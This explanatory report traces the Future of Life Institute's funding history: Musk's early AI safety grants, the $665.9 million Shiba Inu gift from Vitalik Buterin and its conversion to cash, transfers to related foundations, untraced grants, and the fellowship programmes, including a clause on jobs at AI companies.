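# The Future of Life Institute as a funder: the Buterin gift and the case against an AGI race with China

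## The Future of Life Institute before 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that makes grants, lobbies governments and runs public campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). It was a small organisation for its first seven years. In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens that it booked at $665.9 million. FLI has since become best known for its March 2023 open letter, which asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems, and for arguing that the United States and China should not race each other to build AI that matches or exceeds people. To judge whether that argument also influenced how FLI spent the gift, we first need to know what it believed and funded when it had very little money.

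### Founders, board and budget

Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in March 2014. Tegmark was a physicist at MIT, Aguirre was a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Tallinn had co-founded Skype. Krakovna later became a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Chita-Tegmark later became a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University.

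The same five people still make up the whole board. FLI's *Our people* page lists Aguirre as president and chief executive, Tegmark as chair and Chita-Tegmark as secretary. So the people who ran FLI when it had a couple of million dollars to spend also had to decide what to do with several hundred million. According to FLI's *Finances* page, Buterin has no formal or informal role, and Tallinn is the only donor who shares in those decisions, because he votes as one of the five directors.

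Most US nonprofits must file each year a Form 990, a public tax return that lists income, spending, assets, larger grants and senior staff pay. ProPublica, an American newsroom, republishes FLI's returns on a page titled *Future Of Life Institute*. The figures there start with income of $201,329 in 2014. Income then ran between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, and dropped to $482,479 in 2020. That year FLI spent $468,809, paid its officers nothing, and ended with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $2,360,211. By 2025 it was spending $46.2 million a year, nearly a hundred times as much as in 2020.

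FLI was small and relied heavily on a few supporters. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker with a programme on global catastrophic risks, gave it $176,000 in general support in 2020, more than a third of its income that year. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists a core team of six people. Volunteers did some of the other work. One of them, Na Li, built up a group that translated more than 30 of the website's pages into Chinese.

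### Musk's money and the 2015 grants

Most of the grant money in these years came from Elon Musk. In January 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk responded by committing $10 million to such research. FLI then issued a request for proposals, a public call for applications on a theme the funder chooses.

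Nearly 300 applicants answered. FLI chose 37 teams and planned to pay them about $7 million over up to three years, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Open Philanthropy put in $1,186,000 and Musk's pledge covered the rest. (The list of programmes on FLI's *Grantmaking work* page now shows 34 grants for the round, not 37.)

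The projects FLI highlighted in its announcement were mostly academic computer science research. Three teams worked on how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University studied how AI systems could explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional society for AI research, looked for ways a learning system could detect situations its designers never anticipated and behave cautiously in them. Benja Fallenstein, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the more distant problem of keeping a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks) in line with human values.

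FLI also paid for policy work from the start. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, FLI gave $1.5 million of the round, about a fifth, to a policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. It gave a further $136,000 for Heather Roff's study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". None of the projects in FLI's announcement dealt with competition between countries to build more powerful AI.

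### The 2018 round on artificial general intelligence

The second round had a narrower subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, explained that the AI of 2018 was nothing like this, since a program could beat any human at Go or chess and still be unable to learn an unrelated skill. FLI's call for applications, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), used a stricter definition of AGI, a system that can outperform people on all cognitive tasks or learn to. FLI wrote that it chose the subject because many of the funders who had entered AI safety since 2015 were working on immediate problems, and few resources went to the problems that AGI would bring.

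Applicants first sent a short summary, which a panel screened. Those who passed wrote full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a second panel ranked them. FLI would fund only work that made AI more robust or beneficial, not work that simply made it more capable. It expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and closely related fields, and about 30% to areas such as economics, law, policy and outreach. 181 teams requested $47 million, and FLI gave ten of them a total of $2 million.

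| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | A mathematical theory of how to control a superintelligent agent | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Learning people's preferences by asking them to compare options | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Splitting hard reasoning into small tasks, as a way to supervise stronger AI | $225,000 |
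| The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives to keep safety agreements during an AI race | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo, Cambridge | Measuring how general an AI system is, and the risks that follow | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teaching robots moral behaviour through feedback from human teammates | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | Modelling how people cooperate without a prior plan | $150,000 |
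| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Inferring goals from behaviour when several agents interact | $100,000 |
| James Miller, Smith College | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

Two of the ten grants directly concerned races and agreements, and together they received a quarter of the money. According to the abstracts in FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, Dafoe's group planned to study, among other things, the state of AI research and policy thinking in China and the prospects for verifying agreements on how AI is developed and used. FLI funded work on both subjects again years later.

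Han's project used evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that models how successful strategies spread through a population while others die out. His team would model developers who compete for a technological lead and can gain speed by skipping safety procedures. They would then add rewards and punishments, some from other developers and some from institutions, to see which combinations lead developers to follow those procedures. Han wanted to make the race safer "without undue restrictions that would slow down development", and assumed it would continue at nearly full speed.

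Musk also paid for the 2018 round out of the same $10 million pledge. Excluding Open Philanthropy's share of the 2015 awards, the two rounds come to a little under $8 million of his money.

### Two ways of holding charitable money

FLI planned to route the 2018 grants through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. According to the IRS (the US tax authority), the charity has legal control of the money once the donor has paid it in, but the donor can still advise on where it goes. FLI collected the applications, ran the peer review and recommended the winners. The fund then made the grants and handled the paperwork with the winners' universities. This arrangement lets a funder choose grantees without holding the money in its own accounts.

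A supporting organization is a separate charity that carries out its purpose by supporting other charities, usually public ones. US law regulates it less strictly than a private foundation because, according to the IRS, the supported charity is expected to oversee it closely. FLI later used a supporting organization to hold endowment money. FLI's own Form 990 for 2024 reports total assets of $6.35 million, too little to suggest the Buterin gift.

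### Races and arms races

FLI opposed AI races several years before it received the Buterin gift. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers, executives and scholars together at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), two of which concern races. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The eighteenth, "AI Arms Race", reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

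FLI (2017) explained at the time that the eighteenth principle was specifically about weapons, and that Race Avoidance was the principle about companies. Readers can easily take the eighteenth principle more broadly, because an arms race in AI now suggests two governments competing for the most powerful general system. FLI's later position is closest to the last principle on the list, that superintelligence should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

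China was already a small part of the discussion. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) quoted Musk's view that companies have to race or be crushed by rivals who do. She pointed out that the Partnership on AI, an industry body meant to encourage cooperation, consisted mainly of Western organisations, while companies elsewhere, "especially China", were trying to catch up. She asked how to bring researchers everywhere into a common effort on safety standards, but did not propose that anyone stop racing.

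The principles set no limit on how powerful AI may become, and their clause on racing depends on the goodwill of the teams concerned. That is probably why people competing to build advanced AI, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google, could sign them. In August 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles with no votes against.

FLI was much more demanding about weapons. In 2015 it hosted the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, in which a group of AI and robotics researchers opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signers argued that if any major military power pushes ahead with such weapons, a global arms race is virtually inevitable. Because the weapons need no rare or expensive materials, they argued, every significant military will mass-produce them, and sooner or later they will reach terrorists and dictators. The signers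 therefore called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control before the race starts, citing the international agreements against chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

FLI continued to campaign against autonomous weapons for years. *Slaughterbots*, its 2017 short film about swarms of killer drones, drew an estimated 70 million views. In April 2018 it helped with a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. More than 50 researchers joined, and the university backed down in less than a week. In July FLI (2018) announced a pledge not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which also called on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws". By the end of the year 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals had signed. But Tegmark, looking back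 on 2018, wrote that the United Nations effort to limit such weapons had collapsed.

FLI already had an argument for stopping a race through international law, but it had not yet applied that argument to AGI. Its remedy there was research. As of October 2026, FLI still says on its grants page that impeding AI is not the way to a safer future, and that it is better to "accelerate our wisdom in handling it" by funding safety research. Tegmark liked to call this the wisdom race, between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and he wanted wisdom to win. Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where acceleration comes first and steering matters once the rocket picks up speed.

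The sentence now fits poorly with FLI's other statements. In a May 2024 position paper, FLI (2024) opposed "developing or deploying AI technologies that pose large-scale and extreme risk to humanity", which amounts to impeding some AI technologies. Most likely, FLI has just not taken the older sentence down, but it accurately describes the grants FLI made with Musk's money.

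## How the Shiba Inu gift became an endowment

FLI began 2021 with $2.4 million and ended it with $537.1 million. Almost all of the increase came from one gift of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a meme coin (a cryptocurrency people trade mainly as a joke or a gamble). During 2022 FLI passed on nearly all the money, about half of it to two new charities under its own directors. One of those charities now pays for almost everything FLI does.

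### A joke currency and its largest holder

An anonymous developer using the name Ryoshi created SHIB in August 2020 and said he had given half of all the coins to Buterin. He reasoned that the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*). Buyers could treat half the supply as locked away, and the coin gained a link to the best-known person in Ethereum.

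Creators of other meme coins sent Buterin tokens too. According to *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate*, a post on an effective altruism forum, the creators did it as a publicity stunt and assumed he would never cash out. At their peak, his meme coins had a market value of about $13 billion.

In May 2021 he started selling some of them and giving away the proceeds, including 13,292 ether (Ethereum's own currency) to the charity evaluator GiveWell and 1,050 ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 12 May he also sent more than 50 trillion unsold SHIB, along with some other meme coins, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund (CryptoRelief), which was paying for oxygen equipment during a severe wave of COVID-19. Press reports put that gift at $1.2 billion. FLI received the other large batch of SHIB and valued it at $665.9 million.

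### Why $665.9 million in tokens was not $665.9 million in cash

Both valuations multiply a number of tokens by a market price, which is only what somebody paid in the most recent trade, probably a small one. At any moment, a limited number of buyers are willing to pay close to that price, so a very large seller soon has to accept ever lower offers. Other holders who see the sale coming may rush to sell first.

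SHIB's price fell 33% after Buterin's donation to CryptoRelief, which cut the market value of all SHIB by nearly $4 billion, to $7.6 billion. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens. He advised the fund to sell slowly and said it would probably end up with far less than the headline figure.

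FLI had the same problem. Its tokens were worth about 9% of that $7.6 billion, and CryptoRelief was trying to sell an even larger pile into the same market. Buterin expected FLI to realise only $10–25 million, or at most 4% of their book value. That was a reasonable guess given how few buyers there were, but FLI turned the tokens into roughly $500 million of usable money, at least twenty times what he expected.

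How FLI managed this is not public. It had four employees in 2021 and paid salaries to only a couple of people that year. Its 2021 tax return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Intellispect, shows $78,046 in investment management fees and about $1.5 million in miscellaneous professional fees, but does not connect either sum to the sale. FLI may have sold gradually, as Marszalek advised CryptoRelief to do, or found large private buyers, but its accounts do not show which.

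### Two years of losses

A US charity records donated property at its value on arrival, so it reports a loss if it later sells the property for less. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales in 2021. Most of that must have come from SHIB, since FLI had owned very little else. If all of it did, the tokens brought in, or were still worth, about $542 million at the prices in the return.

At the end of 2021 FLI held $78.0 million in cash and short-term savings and $335.0 million in securities not traded on public exchanges. So within eight months it had turned more than $400 million of the gift into assets safer than SHIB. It also listed $123.9 million as "other assets", which may be cryptocurrency it had not yet sold, though the return gives no breakdown.

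The Future of Life Institute's investments did much worse the following year. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 show that they lost $150.8 million in 2022, or 28% of what FLI owned at the start of the year. US shares fell by about a fifth that year, so shares alone probably don't explain the loss, but leftover cryptocurrency might. FLI's digital assets were worth $28,400 by December 2022.

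Assets that FLI sold accounted for $90.0 million of its $150.8 million loss, according to the return that ProPublica republishes. The other $60.8 million was a fall in the value of assets it had not sold. FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left at the end of the year, so it had probably given away securities that lost value while it held them.

FLI started the year with $537.1 million, took in $4.4 million (nearly all of it interest and dividends), spent $379.0 million, lost $150.8 million and finished with $11.6 million. Outside donors gave it $21,898.

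The table shows the same calculation for each year since the gift, in millions of dollars. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Year | Net assets at start | Donations, interest and dividends | Spending, including grants | Investment gains or losses | Net assets at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4 | 673.1 | 16.1 | −122.3 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 537.1 | 4.4 | 379.0 | −150.8 | 11.6 |
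| 2023 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 16.3 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 5.1 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 0.0 | 4.3 |

(The 2021 loss is slightly smaller here than the $123.6 million on sales because net assets also rose by $1.2 million that the return's income and spending do not explain. This was probably a gain on investments FLI still held.)

The losses of 2021 and 2022 totaled $274.4 million, or 41% of the value FLI first put on the gift. Subtracting the 2022 losses from what FLI had at the start of that year leaves about $386 million for it to spend, give away or keep.

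### The Lightcone Foundation

FLI recorded $372.7 million in grants in 2022, but that total may overstate its funding for AI safety. The largest grant we can identify, $162.6 million, went to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a charity registered in Sparks, Nevada. The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong.

The foundation's first tax return, reproduced in full on Siviq, another nonprofit database, lists four directors: Max Tegmark (president), Anthony Aguirre (secretary), Meia Chita-Tegmark (treasurer) and Jaan Tallinn. All four are also directors of FLI, whose only other director is Viktoriya Krakovna. The return lists one of the four as independent and the president and treasurer as related. The foundation had no employees. Its three officers each worked for it about an hour a week, and Tallinn worked less.

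It received $112.6 million of the money as publicly traded securities and apparently the other $50 million in cash. It then earned $0.8 million and gave away $10 million, while its investments lost $5.6 million in value. It ended 2022 with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with $11.6 million in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds.

Lightcone is a supporting organization, so the charity it supports should keep a close watch on it. That charity is the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI also set up in 2022, rather than FLI itself. A majority of Lightcone's directors also made up a majority of the Foundation's directors, so the same people controlled both the endowment and the charity meant to watch over it. The law allows this, but it means that no outsider is overseeing the endowment through the supported charity.

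In the return, Lightcone also explains how it can pay organisations other than the one it supports. It describes such grants as work "in support of the mission" of the Future of Life Foundation, and says the two have the same mission. Its $10 million grant in 2022 went to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity that handled FLI's 2018 grants. Lightcone says it "closely advises and monitors" how that money is used.

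### The Future of Life Foundation and the untraced $180.9 million

The Future of Life Foundation, in Campbell, California, received $25,025,000 from FLI. According to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, the foundation spent nothing in 2022 and kept the money to pay for its work from 2023 onwards. Aguirre was its president and Chita-Tegmark its treasurer. Unlike Lightcone, it has its own programme, starting new organisations that work on the risks of powerful technology. FLI's 2022 accounts treat the $25 million as a grant made, although none of the money had yet paid for charitable work.

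These two transfers account for $187.6 million, which leaves $185.1 million. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page in a database for people seeking grants, lists three more grants that appear to belong to 2022:

- $2,950,000 to the Improve the News Foundation, for work on the quality of public information
- $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, to launch a platform for conserving biodiversity called Wise Ancestors
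- $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation, for fellowships in machine learning

(Kindora prints the wrong year beside these grants, but the dates follow from the number of grants in each return, which another database, Grantable, lists, and from the recipients' own filings.)

The other $180.9 million could not be traced to a recipient. That is nearly half of what FLI granted that year, and more than it gave to Lightcone. A database can miss an entry that is in the full return, so the gap doesn't show that FLI hid the money.

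The money most likely went to a donor-advised fund or another charity that holds investments. That would fit what FLI has since said about the gift, and no known research or advocacy group reported receiving anything close to this amount. If the money went into a donor-advised fund, it became much harder to trace, because the charity that runs such a fund reports the grants as its own and does not have to say who recommended them. Outsiders then depend on the lists of grantees that FLI chooses to publish.

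### How the endowment pays FLI back

After 2022, FLI no longer had enough money of its own to pay for a full year of work. It started 2023 with $11.6 million and a budget of $16.3 million. It has recorded large "contributions" in its accounts each year since then.

The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 report $21.14 million in contributions for 2024, of which $21.05 million was donated investments. The donor of these investments was almost certainly Lightcone. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a grant of exactly $21,050,000 from Lightcone to FLI. FLI wrote that individual and new donors gave it about $85,000 in 2024, which is very close to the remaining contributions.

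The pattern for 2023 is the same on a smaller scale. FLI recorded $4.87 million in contributions, including $4.25 million in investments. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives the year's income as about $625,000 and says the endowment covered the rest of its spending. The $4.25 million accounts for the difference. FLI treated that money as a withdrawal from its savings in the public report, but had to record it as a gift in its formal accounts because a legally separate charity held the savings.

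FLI granted Lightcone a further $6.5 million in 2023, more than it received in investments.

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 name the Lightcone Foundation as the source of $45,197,838 out of $45,234,659 in contributions. All other donors together gave $36,821. FLI says on its website that it has received more than 1,800 donations since it was founded and continually seeks to diversify its funding, but in practice it depends on one gift.

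This steady income let FLI grow quickly. Its payroll rose from $2.6 million in 2023 to $5.0 million in 2025, and its marketing and communications costs rose from $1.0 million to $5.8 million. FLI could also now pay directors who had been unpaid in 2020. In 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421 and Aguirre $391,144. A related organisation paid Tegmark instead in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees.

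It is hard to say how long the money will last. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022 and received $6.5 million from FLI in 2023. It paid FLI at least $66.2 million across 2024 and 2025, and Kindora also lists $8.5 million paid to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Without investment gains or new gifts, these payments would leave Lightcone with less than $80 million, not enough for two more years at the 2025 rate. If the untraced $180.9 million is in another fund that FLI can draw on, the money would last much longer.

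### Grants by year, with the transfers taken out

FLI's yearly totals are a poor guide to how much it gave away, because its accounts put payments to its sister organisations under the same heading as payments to universities and campaign groups. The next table separates the two, in millions of dollars. "Related bodies" are the organisations that FLI's filings list as connected to it.

| Year | Total grants | To related bodies | To a donor-advised fund | To other named recipients | Recipient not traced |
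|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.4 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 372.7 | 187.6 | none identified | 4.2 | 180.9 |
| 2023 | 9.2 | 6.5 | none identified | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | 0.2 | none identified | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown |

From 2021 to 2024, FLI reported in its returns that it gave about $194 million to related bodies and about $16 million to other named organisations. The smaller untraced sums for 2023 and 2024 are probably grants to individuals and foreign organisations, which US charities report separately.

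The $16 million understates FLI's giving because it leaves out grants from the donor-advised fund. The 2023 annual report lists 16 grants worth $8.6 million, including $1.9 million to the research group FAR AI and $1.4 million to the Alignment Research Center. None of the 16 appears among the grants in FLI's own tax return for that year, and together they are more than three times what FLI paid directly to recipients other than Lightcone. The fund probably made most of these grants, because FLI labels each figure "Amount Recommended", and in a donor-advised fund the donor recommends grants and the charity that runs the fund pays them.

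The 2025 accounts give only a total for grants. A note describes FLI's dealings with related organisations in some detail but mentions no grants to them. For example, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for staff and other costs, and FLI owed it $430,343 for consultants. If FLI had transferred a large sum to a related organisation in 2025, its auditors would normally have expected to see it in that note. So most of the $26.7 million probably went to outside groups, which would make 2025 the first year FLI itself paid them more than $10 million.

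The same note shows FLI's ties to other organisations through Aguirre, who sits on the boards of seven: Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust.

### How the gift became widely known

Few people noticed the gift for almost three years, although FLI reported it in its 2021 tax return and in the European Union's register of lobbyists in 2023, at a value of €603 million. Most people first heard of it in March 2024, when *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) appeared in Politico and compared FLI's resources with those of the Brookings Institution and the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation.

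By then FLI's latest public accounts, for 2022, showed less than $12 million in assets. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the organisation had moved the "vast majority" of the gift to a donor-advised fund and to "other nonprofit entities that primarily provide asset management services". He called this a routine arrangement for a nonprofit with a lot of money.

Large charities often keep their investments in a separate organisation, and Lightcone's return supports Cumming's description. But he did not say how much was in each place, and the figures that can be checked don't show where most of the money in the donor-advised fund came from. The known payments into such a fund before his statement are $10 million from FLI in 2021 and $10 million from Lightcone in 2022.

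Politico's $660 million figure was also out of date. FLI received tokens worth that much on paper, but after losses on the sale and in the 2022 markets, it had considerably less to spend. The article said Buterin had apparently received the SHIB only days before he gave it away, which conflicts with Ryoshi's statement that he gave Buterin half the supply when creating the coin.

Critics worried more about FLI's influence than its accounting. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, was concerned about how much such groups sway officials who don't understand the technology very well. Cumming answered that technology companies spend far more to oppose regulation. FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023, and he said the law limits lobbying spending by a charity of its type to $1 million a year.

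### Who controls the money

Buterin attached no conditions to the gift. FLI says so on its website, and it classed the entire $537.1 million as free of donor restrictions in its 2021 tax return. FLI could have spent all of it on nuclear war research or biodiversity without breaking any promise to him.

Lightcone's 2022 return classes all $147.7 million of its money as restricted, most likely because FLI gave it to support the Future of Life Foundation's mission. The restriction has little practical effect, because the mission is broad enough to cover FLI's own work and four of FLI's five directors interpret it.

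Buterin publicly criticised FLI's use of the money in 2026, but he could not redirect it because FLI gives him no formal or informal role in its decisions.

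## The first grants from the new money, 2021 to early 2023

In the 22 months between Buterin's gift and the pause letter, FLI funded very little work on AI policy and, as far as its grants can be traced, none on China. Its money went to young AI safety researchers, a news website run by its own president, and a handful of institutes and charities. It also promised at least $3 million to scientists who study nuclear war. FLI later added opposition to racing to the terms of one of these programmes, the technical fellowships, but probably not until 2024 or later.

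### A $25 million programme

On 3 June 2021, within weeks of receiving the tokens, the Future of Life Institute announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme. That was the most Buterin expected FLI to get for the tokens, so FLI may have picked the figure before it knew how much it would have. The announcement confused some people about the size of the gift. As late as January 2023, VICE World News reported that Buterin had given FLI $25 million.

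The programme was meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically limit what humanity can achieve. FLI set out four aims:

- to reduce such risks directly, for example by making sure that increasingly powerful AI serves humanity's interests
- to prevent things that wreck cooperation between countries, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and nationalism fed by biased media
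- to support institutions and activities that improve cooperation
- to develop shared hopes for the long-term future that give countries a reason to cooperate

Three of the four are about cooperation. FLI said it did not see technology as a zero-sum game, and that people everywhere would most likely "flourish or flounder together". But the only arms race it mentioned was in autonomous weapons, and its example for AI was a research problem.

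FLI also answered the objection that it is naive to expect humanity to give up a destructive technology. It pointed out that several countries had biological weapons programmes around 1970 and that international law now bans such weapons. FLI had cited the same precedent in 2015 to argue against autonomous weapons, but in 2021 it still did not suggest that governments should hold back AGI in this way.

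FLI planned to fund projects through "Shiba Inu Grants" and people through "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships". The fellowships might start with summer programmes for high school students. FLI would announce each competition to its mailing list and would not consider unsolicited applications. Applicants normally needed the backing of a university, research institute or other nonprofit.

Not all of this happened. FLI's grants page lists no programme for high school students and none called a Shiba Inu Grant. By October 2021, FLI was calling the $25 million an "AI Existential Safety Grants Program" on its podcast. This label was much narrower than the one it had used in June, but FLI continued to fund work on other dangers.

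### The technical fellowships

The fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers opened in September 2021. At first FLI wanted only people who would start a PhD in 2022, according to *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. FLI soon also admitted current PhD students who would otherwise have no funding to work on AI existential safety.

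According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, a fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, pays a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and provides $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. FLI also reimburses shortlisted applicants for application fees to up to five PhD programmes.

Postdoctoral fellows get $80,000 a year and the same research fund. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) gives the term as three years, renewed each year if the fellow's progress report is satisfactory. Applicants could come from and work in any country, but needed a mentor at the host university who promised in writing to support their research, according to Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

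FLI accepts two kinds of research as "AI existential safety". Researchers can analyse how AI is most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and which research would make one less likely. Or they can do technical work that might, if it succeeds, bring the risk down to an extremely low level. FLI's examples of technical work include:

- finding out what goes on inside a machine learning system, in order to predict whether it would behave catastrophically in situations unlike those it has already met
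- giving AI systems objectives that do not reward them for deceiving their overseers or amassing resources
- developing mathematical ways to analyse advanced systems
- protecting advanced systems from cyberattack

Work on smaller harms, such as self-driving car crashes or racial bias in predictions of reoffending, does not count unless it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. The same goes for work that makes AI more capable in general. A study of how competition between countries raises that risk might barely fit the definition, but none of FLI's examples is about governments, treaties or AI races. FLI later created a separate fellowship for US–China AI governance.

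The table shows the number of fellows in each class, as listed on FLI's pages in autumn 2026. The postdoctoral figures come from FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page.

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 |

(In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed one of the 2026 fellows, Yawen Duan, under 2023 and at a different university. He may have won a second award, or FLI may have corrected the entry.)

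After a first class of nine, FLI never chose more than four people a year. If all 21 complete their terms, their stipends and research funds will come to about $5.3 million, plus tuition. Open Philanthropy paid half the cost for those in 2022 who also won its own AI fellowship. That probably explains the $161,865 that FLI gave that year to the Good Ventures Foundation, the charity through which Open Philanthropy made many of its grants.

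Six of the 17 PhD fellows are listed at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the work FLI credits to the programme is technical. Three fellows from the first class, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, contributed to a 2023 survey of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Eleven of the 15 papers on FLI's list came from the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, who was also in the first class and is now an assistant professor at Toronto. Some of the laboratory's papers test whether groups of AI agents cooperate or exploit one another when they share a resource.

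### A condition about jobs at AI companies

Anyone who accepts one of these fellowships must now confirm that they know what FLI thinks of moving from the fellowship to a company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". FLI considers such a move "a net negative for humanity", even if the job is on a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies.

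Fellows also agree that if they join one of these companies within two years of finishing, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonus or stock options, to a charity that both they and FLI accept. A fellow hired on $300,000 a year would give away $150,000. FLI doesn't specify how long the donations must continue or what it would do if a fellow stopped paying.

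FLI says it made the rule because it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company has a motive to go easy on that company. The drawback is that much of the research on making the most powerful models safe takes place inside these companies, where the models are, so strong candidates who want to do that work may take funding from someone else. The rule is also awkward for FLI because one of its own directors, Viktoriya Krakovna, went to work at DeepMind.

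The clause is undated. A call for applicants that the forum user mmfli posted in autumn 2023 describes the stipends, research funds and deadlines in detail but doesn't mention the condition. The clause was on FLI's website by August 2026, after the latest round had closed. FLI had little reason to add a condition for new fellows after it stopped accepting applications, so it most likely introduced the clause for the 2024 or 2025 round. An earlier date is possible, because the 2023 call was short and might have left the condition out.

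The clause is therefore good evidence that FLI's opposition to racing later changed the terms of its funding, though not of what FLI believed in 2021. It is aimed at companies rather than governments. The five companies FLI names are all American, but a fellow who joined a Chinese company of the same kind would also have agreed to donate half their pay.

The fellowships are now closed. The PhD round ended on 21 November 2025 and the postdoctoral round on 5 January 2026. FLI accepted no applications in autumn 2026, calling this a pause to "reassess its direction for the future", and has given no date for reopening.

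### The direct grants of 2021

FLI also gave money to organisations directly. Its 2021 tax return, as reproduced by Intellispect, lists three recipients. The largest sum, $10 million, went into a donor-advised fund. FLI gave $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "improved truth-finding tools", and $120,000 to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act.

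The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave 96% of that year's money for outside organisations to the Improve the News Foundation, which FLI's own president, Max Tegmark, ran. Tegmark founded it, according to his profile on FLI's website, and *Max Tegmark*, a page on the foundation's news site, describes him as president of both organisations. The grant did fit the programme FLI had announced in June, which listed media bias among the causes of nationalism, and Tegmark researches how to detect biased news with machine learning.

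FLI gave the foundation another $2.95 million in 2022. Over the two years, about $7.6 million can be traced from FLI's own accounts to organisations that its filings do not list as related. Of that, $6.2 million went to Improve the News and $1.1 million to Wise Ancestors, where Anthony Aguirre sits on the board, leaving about $280,000 for all other recipients. It isn't clear whether Tegmark and Aguirre recused themselves from these decisions.

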